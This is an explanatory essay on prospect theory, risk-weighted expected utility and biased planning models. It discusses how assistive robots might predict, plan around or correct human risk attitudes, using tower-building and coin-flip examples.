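| Choice | How people learned the odds | Majority choice | Median CPT parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light, 5% chance of a $500 ticket | In words | Stop | Stop, if the late fee is below $41 |
| Maze, 5% chance of 25 or a certain 2 | In words | Gamble | Gamble |
| Maze, 1.6 with a 5% chance of losing 10, or about 0.9 | In words | Play safe | Play safe |
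| Towers online | From videos | Stable | Unstable |
| Towers in the laboratory | From practice | Stable | Unstable |

### Odds that people read and odds that they see

Psychologists have found that people often choose differently when they read the odds of a gamble than when they learn them by watching outcomes, a difference called the description–experience gap. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives an example close to the towers. Most people choose a 10% chance of £10 over a certain £1 when they read a description of the options, but most prefer the certain £1 when they learn the payoffs from a series of draws. People choose as if they give a rare outcome too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it from experience.

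Tversky and Kahneman estimated their parameters from described gambles, whereas the tower-builders learned the odds from videos or practice. This difference could explain why the parameters fail to predict choices between the towers. With the median curvature, a builder prefers the stable tower if she gives a 20% chance a weight below 0.23, which is only slightly less than the usual 0.26. She can therefore prefer it while still overweighting the chance a little. This fits a caution by the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Ido Erev, which *Experience and rationality under risk* repeats, that choices based on description and experience can differ even if CPT's fitted weights show no underweighting of rare events.

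The gap may arise because people rely on small samples, in which rare events are often missing. This could well have happened in the laboratory. Someone who builds the unstable tower five times during practice has a 33% chance of never seeing it stand, and would then have good reason to avoid it. Missing the rare event cannot explain the online result, because everyone saw exactly one success in five. People may also give more weight to recent outcomes, which could apply to the videos if the successful tower came early.

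The usual size of the gap suggests that it is only part of the explanation. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* cites a meta-analysis in which the average gap was 18.7 percentage points for choices between a safe and a risky option, and 7 points when both options were risky. If learning from experience had raised the share of stable towers by 18.7 points, about 65% of the online participants and 56% of the laboratory participants would have chosen the stable tower from a description. A majority would still have gone against the median parameters. The gap here could be larger or smaller than average. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* counts events as rare when their chance is below 20%, so the unstable tower is right at the cutoff.

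Experience does not always make people cautious about gains. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) used gambles with two equally likely outcomes. People who learned from experience took more risks with gains than with losses, which reverses the usual pattern for gambles that are described to people.

In a direct test, one group would be told that the unstable tower stands 20% of the time, and another group would watch the videos. The test could then add a tower that falls only 10% of the time. If the gap between description and experience explains the choices, people who watch the videos should be more willing to risk this tower than people who are told the odds, because the rare event is now a collapse. A general dislike of risk gives no reason to expect that difference.

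The gap between reading about a risk and experiencing it also matters for the yellow-light test. Survey participants read that the light had a 5% chance of turning red. Real drivers have approached thousands of yellow lights and seldom gotten a ticket, so they may give the ticket less weight and accelerate more often. A car that relied on the survey would then overestimate how many drivers stop, which is the dangerous kind of error.

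### Later studies with people

There seems to be no published replication of the driving survey or the tower task. The later studies use other tasks and support CPT less clearly than their conclusions suggest.

Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, asked 82 people to imagine crossing a supermarket during the COVID-19 pandemic. In nine scenarios, they chose between a short path past people who might cough on them, a long and safer path, and one in between. The researchers compared three models of these choices: expected risk, a cautious model that concentrates on the worst outcomes, and CPT. Their average deviations from people's choices were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, where 0 is a perfect match.

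The scoring method guaranteed that CPT would fit participants' choices at least as well as the other two models. The researchers worked out three patterns of choice, which they called expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive. They scored expected risk by a participant's deviation from the first pattern, the cautious model by the smaller deviation from the first two, and CPT by the smallest deviation from any of the three. CPT would therefore score at least as well as the others even if people chose paths at random. The study offers better evidence on two other points. No participant followed the expected-risk pattern in all nine scenarios, and a questionnaire about general risk-taking did not predict which paths people chose (p = 0.94), so a robot may learn little by asking people how adventurous they are.

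Some recent studies, including Smith and Zhang's *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (2025) and the study by Tung and colleagues, rely on simulated partners, so they cannot show how well CPT describes real people.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, added physical effort to the choice. Ten people held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target 25 centimetres away. The robot either helped or pushed sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each attempt, the participant could relax or brace against the push. Five people braced almost regardless of the odds, and the other five braced more often as a push became more likely.

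Lin and colleagues fitted CPT and a plain logistic regression, and found that the two described the choices about equally well. Their own formula shows why this is a poor result for CPT. If success is worth 1, failure −1 and the effort of bracing C, then

log-odds of bracing = β × (2 × w(p) − C)

where p is the chance of a push and w(p) is its decision weight. If w(p) equals p, this is exactly a logistic regression on p. It is also the noisy rational model with a personal cost of effort. Transforming the probabilities therefore improved the fit very little, and the fitted parameters of the weighting function changed a good deal with the starting values of the search. With ten people and five probabilities, the study is too small to rule the transformation out.

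The researchers also conclude that people underestimated small risks, because those who responded to the odds braced in fewer than 10% of attempts when the chance of a push was 10%. The comparison is misleading, since bracing as often as pushes occur is not the best policy. With an effort cost of 1.2, close to the model's estimate for several of these people, bracing is worthwhile only when the chance of a push is above 60%, so someone who correctly judged the chance to be 10% would never brace.

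Some of those who always braced explained why afterwards. One said, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance". Another cared only about succeeding and did not mind the extra effort. Neither reason requires a distorted view of the odds. CPT can imitate both people by setting the penalty for effort close to zero, though the first seems to have braced because they doubted the robot.

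## Whether a risk attitude is a mistake or a preference

A robot that only has to stay out of Ruth's way can predict that she will choose the stable tower, and it doesn't need to know whether her caution is a mistake. If it builds towers for her, it has to decide between the tower she would choose and the one that earns more points on average. Calling her caution irrational assumes a standard of rational choice, and her caution is irrational under some of the main standards but not others.

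### Expected reward and expected utility

Under the strictest standard, Ruth should maximise expected reward. The usual defence is that the option with the higher average earns more in the long run, but here that takes a very large number of towers. Someone who builds 100 unstable towers has a 46% chance of earning less than she would have from 100 stable ones, and after 1,000 towers the chance is still about 23%. The standard also doesn't allow for someone to value an extra point differently depending on how many they already have.

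Expected utility theory allows such a scale and requires only that preferences be consistent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. Ruth's choice is therefore rational under the square-root scale tried earlier. If the rewards already measure how much she wants each outcome in this sense, the two standards coincide.

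One of the axioms, independence, requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common. The French economist Maurice Allais attacked it in 1953 with a pair of choices. In a common version, a lottery has 100 tickets and the player draws one:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
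| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B, and D over C. In each pair the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so under the axiom people should ignore that column. Without it, the first pair is identical to the second, and anyone who takes A should take C. No utility function fits both popular choices, because preferring A to B requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring D to C requires the opposite. The money managers who switched between Tversky and Kahneman's two stock-index problems broke the axiom in the same way.

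Allais thought the axiom was wrong because sensible people knowingly broke it. Leonard Savage had built his own theory of rational choice on a version of the axiom, but he also chose A and D at first. He then laid the options out by ticket, decided he had made an error, and switched from D to C.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

The philosopher Lara Buchak sides with the people who choose A and D. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she argues that a rational person may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as about their average utility. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, ranks the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, x_K:

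value = u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(chance of at least x_K) × [u(x_K) − u(x_{K−1})]

In Buchak's rule, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the rule reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less than they do under expected utility. CPT uses the same arithmetic for gains, but Buchak offers her rule as a standard for rational people. The person knows the true probabilities, and r expresses how much she cares about a secure minimum compared with a chance of something better.

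Suppose r(p) = p², $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million a utility of 2, and nothing a utility of 0. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.990, so A ranks higher. C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.0200, so D ranks higher. The rule also permits Ruth's choice of the stable tower. Even if every point is worth the same to her, she prefers that tower whenever r(0.2) is below 0.19, which is true even for r(p) = p^1.04.

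Critics object that such a person cannot keep to her own plans. Suppose she can delay choosing between A and B until she learns whether her ticket is one of the first 11. If it is not, she gets $1 million either way. If it is, she must choose between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her, so she takes it. Waiting leads her to choose B, although she preferred A at first. She would pay to avoid free information or to bind herself in advance, which an expected-utility maximiser never needs to do.

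A related objection uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that look acceptable one at a time but guarantee a loss together. Suppose she owns one ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $1 if it lands tails. With r(p) = p², each ticket on its own is worth 25 cents to her. If she priced them separately, she would be willing to sell both to a trader for 60 cents, giving up a guaranteed dollar.

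In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) defends her theory against Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, and against James Joyce, over Allais's choices and Dutch books. Her theory offers a good answer to the Dutch book argument because it values a bet together with everything else the person holds. If someone holds two tickets that together guarantee a dollar, selling the first leaves them with a coin toss for the dollar, so they should ask 75 cents for it. They can then sell the second for 25 cents and lose nothing.

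The changed plan is harder to defend. A supporter can say that the person foresees her change of mind and pays to prevent it because she values the guarantee. An expected-utility theorist will reply that once she knows she did not draw any of tickets 12 to 100, those tickets should not affect what she does next. They disagree about whether outcomes that can no longer happen may still count, and neither side can settle this by observing how people choose.

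### Small gambles and large ones

Under expected utility theory, caution is justified only if the utility function curves enough. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved a calibration theorem which implies that, if utility depends on a person's total wealth, justifying caution about small gambles requires an absurd amount of curvature. An example is a woman who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she is, and to whom an extra dollar never matters more as she gets richer.

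1. Her refusal means that the next $110 would add no more utility than her last $100 did. On average, then, each of those 110 dollars is worth at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 100.
2. A dollar at the top of this range is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. The top and bottom are $210 apart, so the value of a dollar falls by at least 1/11 with every $210 of wealth.
3. Give a dollar at her present wealth a value of 1. The next $210 are worth at most 210, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. However large the prize, this series never adds up to more than 2,310.
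4. In the other direction, dollars gain at least a tenth in value with every $210 she loses. Losing $1,680, which is eight such steps, costs her at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2,400.

She would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars. Ruth would look just as strange if each point were a dollar and her utility of wealth had the exponential form common in economics. If her utility curved just enough for her to prefer the stable tower, she would also refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning any sum, however large.

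The argument relies on the reader's sense that nobody behaves like this. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, cite stronger support from experiments by Cox and others, in which some people's choices over small and large bets fitted no utility function of this kind. So if utility attaches to total wealth, the second standard allows Ruth little more risk aversion than the first, because a sensible utility curve is almost straight over 105 points.

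Buchak's rule avoids the problem. With r(p) = p² and dollars at face value, a person refuses an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, but accepts any even bet that could win more than three times what it could lose. Theories with a reference point, such as CPT, can avoid the problem too, and Rabin and Richard Thaler proposed one. Khaw and colleagues reply that valuing money in that way lets others take it from you at little risk to themselves, which leaves the puzzle of why the mind would work like that.

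### How random error can produce caution

Khaw and colleagues show how someone who doesn't dislike risk could still make risk-averse choices. They assume that people judge a gamble by a quick sense of how large the amounts are, much as they judge the number of dots in a cloud without counting. When people compare two clouds of dots, their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers rather than the difference, which suggests that the mind represents numbers on a logarithmic scale and is equally imprecise at every point on it. Studies of number comparison and price estimates suggest that people use a similar scale for written numbers.

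The person chooses between a certain amount C and a probability p of a larger amount X. She knows p exactly.

1. Her mind registers log X and log C, each with a separate random error. The errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation ν, so they favour neither option.
2. She has a rough idea of which amounts to expect. On the logarithmic scale, her expectations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
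3. The best estimate of an amount combines the blurred impression with the expectation. The impression gets a weight of s = σ² / (σ² + ν²), which is below 1 whenever there is any blur.
4. She takes the gamble if p times her estimate of X exceeds her estimate of C. In terms of the blurred impressions, the one for X must exceed the one for C by more than (1/s) × log(1/p).
5. The difference between the two impressions varies around log(X/C) with a standard deviation of √2 × ν. With Φ for the cumulative bell curve, the probability that she gambles is therefore

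P(gamble) = Φ( [log(X/C) − (1/s) × log(1/p)] / (√2 × ν) )

She gambles half the time when X/C = (1/p)^(1/s). A fair gamble has X/C = 1/p, which is smaller because 1/s is greater than 1, so she turns down a fair gamble more than half the time.

The bias comes from the third step. Relying partly on expectations is sensible when impressions are blurred, but it compresses the ratio between the two amounts from X/C to (X/C)^s without a matching adjustment to p. The gamble is worthwhile if X/C exceeds 5, and for the towers it is 105/20 = 5.25. With σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07, s is 0.93, so she typically treats the prize as only about 4.7 times the sure amount.

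Those two values come from a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people an even chance of a larger sum for five cents. Khaw and colleagues chose them to fit one participant, who accepted half the time when the prize was about 10.7 cents, 7% more than the fair prize of 10 cents. (The rounded values give 10.5 cents.) In the formula for the towers, the same values predict that people build the stable one 75% of the time, as Kwon and colleagues observed in the laboratory. The match is partly luck, since the values describe one person making small bets. But it shows how random error can exceed the one-half bound if it enters before the comparison rather than at the end.

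The formula depends on the stakes only through the ratio X/C, so it predicts that caution will persist however small the gamble. Khaw and colleagues tested this with 20 students at Columbia University. Each student made several hundred choices between receiving an amount from $5.55 to $31.40 for certain and a 58% chance of one to four times as much. The amounts and probability were chosen to discourage exact arithmetic. The students' choices depended mainly on the ratio, although the pattern was less regular at the highest stakes. The formula also fitted the choices better than the noisy rational rule with a curved utility function, which has the same number of parameters. With parameters fitted to each student, the data favoured the noisy-perception model by a factor of more than 10²⁶.

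The most distinctive evidence comes from differences between people. In the noisy rational model, β and the curvature of the utility function are separate, so there is no reason to expect erratic people to be more risk-averse. In Khaw and colleagues' model, both traits increase with ν, and the more erratic students in their experiment were generally more risk-averse. They report that Garcia and others replicated this link and could predict both traits from how well people compared clouds of dots. They also cite an experiment by Gerhardt and others in which people became more risk-averse when they had to keep something else in mind.

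With losses, the same compression of perceived amounts makes people gamble too often, and noisy perception of probabilities can produce a weighting curve much like the one in CPT. However, people became more cautious when Holt and Laury raised real stakes to hundreds of dollars, which a formula that depends only on the ratio of the payoffs does not predict. Khaw and colleagues accept that ordinary curvature in the utility function may add to caution over large sums.

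Whether such a person makes a mistake depends on the standard we judge her by. Given her blurred impressions, no rule would earn her more on average. But she wants only the money and would choose differently with exact figures, so she has good reason to welcome a correction. We could test whether blur explains Ruth's choice by raising the prize for the unstable tower to 200 points. The formula with these values predicts that she will then almost always gamble. If she still takes the certain 20, blur of this size cannot be the reason, and a real taste for certainty becomes more plausible.

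### The same patterns without risk

If caution comes from the difficulty of valuing a gamble, it should also appear in an equally difficult task that carries no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with imaginary boxes of money. In one task, 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty. In the lottery version, the participant gets the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, she gets the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. A taste for risk cannot affect the value of a mirror, so anyone who values it at anything other than $2.50 has made an error.

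Participants valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They paid too much when few boxes held money and too little when most did, and they showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. Those who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors also showed them most strongly with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behavior behind theories such as CPT comes from mistakes in handling complexity rather than from true risk preferences.

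Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and blamed the result on a confusing experiment. Simonsohn summarises their case on the blog Data Colada. Three quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got them all right, the median participant priced mirrors at exactly their expected value and lotteries as CPT predicts. Across all participants, 21% valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* makes a similar criticism of how participants stated their values, and reports that 55% valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes.

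Careless answers can produce the pattern CPT predicts. The right price for a 10% share of $25 is $2.50, near the bottom of the scale, so a participant who answers at random will usually price it too high. The same participant will usually price a 90% share, worth $22.50, too low. When Wu instead had people choose between two options, which removes this problem, they took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but their choices between mirrors and sure amounts showed no such difference.

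Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects to the use of the median. Even among participants who made no errors in training, the average price of a mirror differed from its expected value in the direction CPT predicts (p < 0.001 for every task), and the link between mirrors and lotteries remained. He adds that the training questions were meant to teach, and that error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half as participants worked through them. He also denies claiming that people treat lotteries and mirrors identically.

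The reply shows that some careful participants still misprice mirrors, but it doesn't rule out careless answers as the cause. Oprea reports that about 75% of the deviations went in CPT's direction. For gains with chances of 10%, 25%, 75% or 90%, between 75% and 90% of answers picked evenly at random from $0 to $25 would do the same. Random answers also pull averages towards the middle of the scale. A person who answers carelessly in one task probably does so in the other, a point the critics make in a revised version whose abstract appears in Wu (2025), *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

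The experiment is therefore better evidence that difficulty can produce these patterns than that it produces most of them in ordinary gambles. Wakker (2025) argues in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* that even a clean result would support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, which should also operate without risk, and in 1979 they called its consequences "normatively unacceptable". On that reading, the fourfold pattern does not justify Ruth's choices.

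### Letting people reconsider

A more direct way to find mistakes is to ask people whether they stand by their choices. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), which turns Savage's second thoughts into an experiment. Participants first reported, with money at stake, which axioms they wanted their decisions to obey, and then chose between lotteries. If a participant's choices broke an axiom she had endorsed, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let her reconsider. Many participants endorsed the standard axioms and then revised their choices to fit them.

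For those people, breaking the axiom was a mistake by their own standards. The result counts against Buchak's reading of Allais's choices as a considered preference, at least for them, although some may have revised their choices only to look consistent. It is weaker evidence about Ruth, because a person can obey every axiom of expected utility and still be risk-averse. Someone who repairs an inconsistency between two choices may therefore keep all of her caution.

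### A helper that corrects and a helper that plans around

A robot that knows about a person's risk attitude can plan around it or correct it. Kwon and colleagues' robot planned around it, by expecting the person to choose the stable tower and reaching for a cup that the person did not need. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a robot that corrects it.

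A simulated person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing the odds, and distorts the payouts and frequencies she has seen as cumulative prospect theory (CPT) describes. A robot sees which machine she picks and which kind of prize comes out, but not what the prizes are worth to her. It looks for distorted prize values that would explain her choices, and then removes the distortion from those values. It can override her choice and play the machine with the higher expected reward.

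Koller and colleagues ran 300 trials of 300 plays in each of two settings, and gave the robot the exact parameters of her bias:

| Player | Average return when the risky machine pays more | Average return when the safe machine pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased player | 100.4 | 155.9 |
| Biased player alone | 82.0 | 161.4 |
| Biased player with the robot | 84.1 | 159.2 |

Where taking risks was the better strategy, the robot recovered only about 12% of the loss caused by the bias, and the gain was not quite significant (p = 0.058). Where caution was better, the biased player without the robot outperformed the unbiased one, and the robot's correction made her significantly worse off (p = 0.012). These results are weak for a helper that knew the bias perfectly, and a real helper would have to estimate it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an earlier paper on the same kind of problem,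 found that a helper with the wrong model of a person can be worse than having no helper. In that case, the helper assumed that the person chose almost optimally when she was still learning.

In the simulation, the person also wants only the highest return, so her caution is an error by definition. Whether caution is an error in real people is disputed, and theorists have proved that choices alone cannot settle the question.

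The case for correcting a person's caution is strongest if it comes from blurred perception or from the effort of working out a gamble's value. The person and the robot then have the same goal, and the robot is better at arithmetic. If it copies her, it repeats her errors for as long as it works for her. Wakker notes that economists already use prospect theory to remove distortions from people's choices and estimate what would serve them best. Correction also helps more as the prize grows. Copying Ruth loses 1 point per tower at a prize of 105, but 20 at a prize of 200 if she still refuses to gamble.

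A robot can plan around Ruth's choices without knowing why she makes them. If Buchak is right and Ruth cares about a secure minimum, a robot that builds unstable towers for her takes away something she wants in exchange for a slightly higher average score. At the original prize, deferring to her gives up less than 5% of the expected points, which is a small loss for avoiding that mistake.

Guessing her attitude instead would be unreliable, because people judge each other's caution poorly. Liu and colleagues found that 47% of participants thought others were more willing to take risks than they were themselves, while 14% thought the reverse. Participants expected others to be indifferent between a certain $100 and a 50% chance of $200, but on average they preferred the certain $100 themselves. A designer who relied on such impressions would build a robot that takes more risks than its owners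 want.

The robot can show Ruth each tower's expected points and the chance of ending the afternoon with fewer, then ask which tower she wants. If she switches, her caution was probably an error. If she keeps the stable tower, the robot has good reason to build it. A car waiting at a yellow light has no time to ask the other driver, but it isn't deciding for her, so it only needs to plan around what she will do.

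## Biases in beliefs, patience and planning over several steps

The choice between the towers took one step and had one payoff. Most of what people do takes several steps, which leaves more room for error. A person may care too little about what comes later, misjudge where an action will lead, or wrongly predict what she will do next.

### The Bellman equation and its biased versions

To choose well over several steps, a person has to value each action by everything that may follow from it. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, breaks this into single steps. For each action, she adds the reward of the next step to the value of the situation she will then be in, and averages over the situations that might follow. The value of her present situation is the result for the best action:

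V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + ρ × V(s′)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ is a possible next one, P is the true probability of reaching it with action a, and r is the reward for that step. The discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. (Most papers write γ, which already stands for probability weighting here.)

Suppose a builder can lay a narrow base and collect 12 points immediately, or a wide base and collect 20 points one step later. With a discount factor of ρ = 0.9, the wide base is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, so she chooses it. With ρ = 0.5, it is worth 10 points, so she chooses the narrow base.

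Chan and colleagues created the simulated people for their tests of reward inference by changing one part of this equation at a time. In the table, P and V′ are short for P(s′ | s, a) and V(s′):

| Departure | Part of the equation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Maximum | Average the values of the actions, each weighted by exp(β × value) |
| Short-sightedness | Discounting | r + ρ_low × V′, where ρ_low is smaller than ρ |
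| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting | (r + V′) / (1 + k × V′) in place of r + ρ × V′ |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities | Pⁿ in place of P, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Probabilities | P × exp(q × (r + ρ × V′)) in place of P, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Loss aversion | Reward | log(1 + r) for a gain, −c × log(1 + size of the loss) for a loss |
| Attention to peaks | Sum | The larger of r and (1 − e) × r + e × V′ |

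Short-sightedness also has a second version, in which the person cares equally about the next h steps and ignores everything after them.

The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence random events. As the bias parameter n grows, the person acts more as if the most likely outcome were certain. At n = 2, a tower with an 80% chance of standing seems to have a 94% chance, and the unstable tower's 20% chance seems like 6%. Despite its name, this bias makes people less willing to take long shots. If n is above about 1.04, someone seeking points prefers the stable tower.

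Optimism depends on the stakes as well as the odds. With q = 0.01, the unstable tower seems to have a 42% chance of standing when the prize is 105 points and 67% when it is 210. Pessimism uses the same formula with a negative q, so a larger prize can make the tower worth less. At q = −0.01, the tower is worth 8.4 points with a prize of 105 but only 6.5 with a prize of 200, because the larger prize seems much less likely. This violates the first axiom of coherent risk measures, under which a larger prize can't make an option riskier.

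The formula for loss aversion leaves the probabilities unchanged and transforms the reward of each step separately, so the total value depends on how the rewards are divided among the steps. Gaining 20 points at once has a value of log 21, or 3.0, but gaining 10 points twice has a value of 4.8. For losses, the formula favours a single step. With c = 2, losing 10 points at once has a value of −4.8, while losing 1 point ten times has a value of −13.9.

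Chan and colleagues take their formula for hyperbolic discounting from earlier work by Alexander and Brown. It values a single prize R that is d steps away at R / (1 + d × k × R), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly as d increases. Someone who follows this formula never changes her mind between two single prizes as they get closer, although psychologists associate such a curve with people who do. She prefers R₁ after d steps to R₂ after d + 1 steps whenever 1/R₁ + d × k is less than 1/R₂ + (d + 1) × k, and d × k cancels out, so her preference doesn't depend on how far away the prizes are. Her preference stays the same because the Bellman equation values a later situation in the same way as she will value it once she is there.

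### Naive and sophisticated planners

To model such changes of mind, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, add a counter d for the delay before each reward. A reward then counts for 1 / (1 + k × d) of its size. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

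For a plan with several steps, the value of an action is

value(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + average of value(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the reward and a′ is the action she expects to take next. A naive planner predicts a′ with the counter at d + 1, as if her future self would weigh everything the way she weighs it today. A sophisticated planner predicts a′ with the counter back at 0, which is how she will see the choice when she gets there. Both choose with some random error, and both really act with the counter at 0, so only the sophisticated planner predicts herself correctly.

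Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for somewhere to eat. Alice and Beth both think a vegetarian café is better than a doughnut shop, but the shortest way to the café passes a branch of the shop. There is another branch slightly closer to where they start, and a longer route to the café that avoids both. Suppose the café is worth 20, a doughnut is worth 10 and k = 1 (illustrative figures):

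| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Doughnut shop on the short route | 6 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Café by the short route | 8 | 20/9 = 2.22 |
| Café by the long route | 10 | 20/11 = 1.82 |

Alice is naive and sets off on the short route. At the door of the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 10 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth 20/3 ≈ 6.7, so she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and knows that she would stop for a doughnut on the short route, so she takes the long one. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, since she expects to give in anyway.

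Alice's walk makes little sense for anyone who chooses consistently, because a person who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop. An observer who allows for temptation can use the walk to estimate how much she values the café. If a doughnut is still worth 10, the café must be worth between 15 and 30, because she would not have set out for it if it were worth less and would not have stopped on the way if it were worth more. Evans and colleagues got a similar result from a program that considered many combinations of rewards, beliefs, noise and discounting at once. Their results suggested that Alice was either very erratic or naive, and that if she was naive, the café was better than the doughnut shop but not by too much.

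In another example, someone chose a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program still gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, while a version that didn't allow for changes of mind inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The 59% is only slightly above even, and it rises if the program's prior makes very erratic people rarer. So even when the model includes the right bias, its inference depends heavily on the assumed amount of random error.

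Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They had already seen two walks that pointed to a preference for the café, which favored these explanations. The ratings show that the program's inferences about temptation resemble people's, but they can't show whether those inferences are accurate, because the walkers were drawings on a grid with no real preferences.

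A false belief can look like a bias too. Beth's detour would also make sense if she were heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Evans and colleagues allow for this by giving the person her own probabilities about the world, which she updates by Bayes' rule when she sees something new. This distinguishes ignorance from optimism, because someone who wrongly believes the shop is open stops believing it when she sees the locked door, while an optimist overrates her chances even when she knows the odds.

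### Risk attitudes over several steps

Risk attitudes cause a similar problem, even for someone who doesn't discount the future. Suppose a person wins $100 if two coin flips both land heads. If she judges the gamble as a whole, the 25% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.29 under the 1992 median parameters of CPT, and the gamble is worth as much to her as a certain $25. If she judges it flip by flip, each flip gets a weight of 0.42, the two together get 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.18, and the gamble is worth as much as a certain $14. Under expected reward, the weight is 0.25 either way, because true probabilities multiply.

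The gap widens with the number of steps. If a prize depends on winning ten coin flips in a row, the true chance is about 1 in 1,000. CPT gives the prize nearly 15 times that weight when the flips are judged as a whole, but less than a fifth of it when they are judged one by one. The same four parameters can therefore describe someone eager to buy lottery tickets or someone who sees almost no value in them. CPT doesn't specify how many steps a drive or an afternoon of tower-building contains, so the modeller has to decide.

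A person who judges gambles as a whole will also make plans that she later drops. Suppose that after the first head she may take a certain $45 instead of flipping again. Beforehand, she compares two plans:

1. Flip twice. The plan is worth 0.29 × v($100) = 16.7.
2. Stop after the first head. This is an even chance of $45, worth 0.42 × v($45) = 12.0.

She plans to flip twice. But once the first coin lands heads, the second flip is worth 0.42 × v($100) = 24.2 to her and the $45 is worth 28.5, so she stops. The same reversal happens for any certain amount between about $37 and $66. Stopping for $45 also costs her money on average, since the second flip has an expected value of $50.

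Critics object to this same change of plan in Buchak's rule, and the distinction between Alice and Beth applies here too. A naive gambler values the game at almost $25 because she expects to flip twice. A sophisticated gambler knows that she will stop, so she values the game at about $17 and would rather play without the offer of $45. A gambler who judges flip by flip plans from the start to take the $45, and does so. Putting CPT inside the Bellman equation models this third gambler, who sticks to her plan but gives much less weight to distant prizes.

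The 2020 robot model, which the tower experiments used, avoids the issue by applying CPT only to the present step and assuming that the person will choose rationally from then on. This assumption made no difference in the tower experiments, which involved no later choices. In the coin game, the model describes a person who expects that she will flip again later for the extra $5 on average. When she reaches that step, the model applies CPT to it too, and she takes the $45. She is naive in the same way as Alice. Nobody has tested whether people facing a series of risks plan like this.

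### Partners with unknown or different risk attitudes

So far the modeller has known the person's risk attitude, but a robot that meets someone for the first time does not know it. Smith and Zhang built an agent that uses CPT to reason about its partner's risk attitude and adapts to it. Compared with an agent that assumes a rational partner, they report significant improvements in simulations in team performance, smoothness of coordination, predictability, and how well the agent respected its partner's risk preferences.

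The simplest form of such adaptation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be a cautious player, who builds the stable tower 75% of the time, or a noisy points-seeker, who builds it 27% of the time. After three stable towers in a row, the odds that the partner is cautious are (0.75/0.27)³, or about 21 to 1, and the agent expects a fourth with a probability of 73%. An agent that assumes its partner is a noisy points-seeker would still put the probability at 27%, even after a hundred stable towers.

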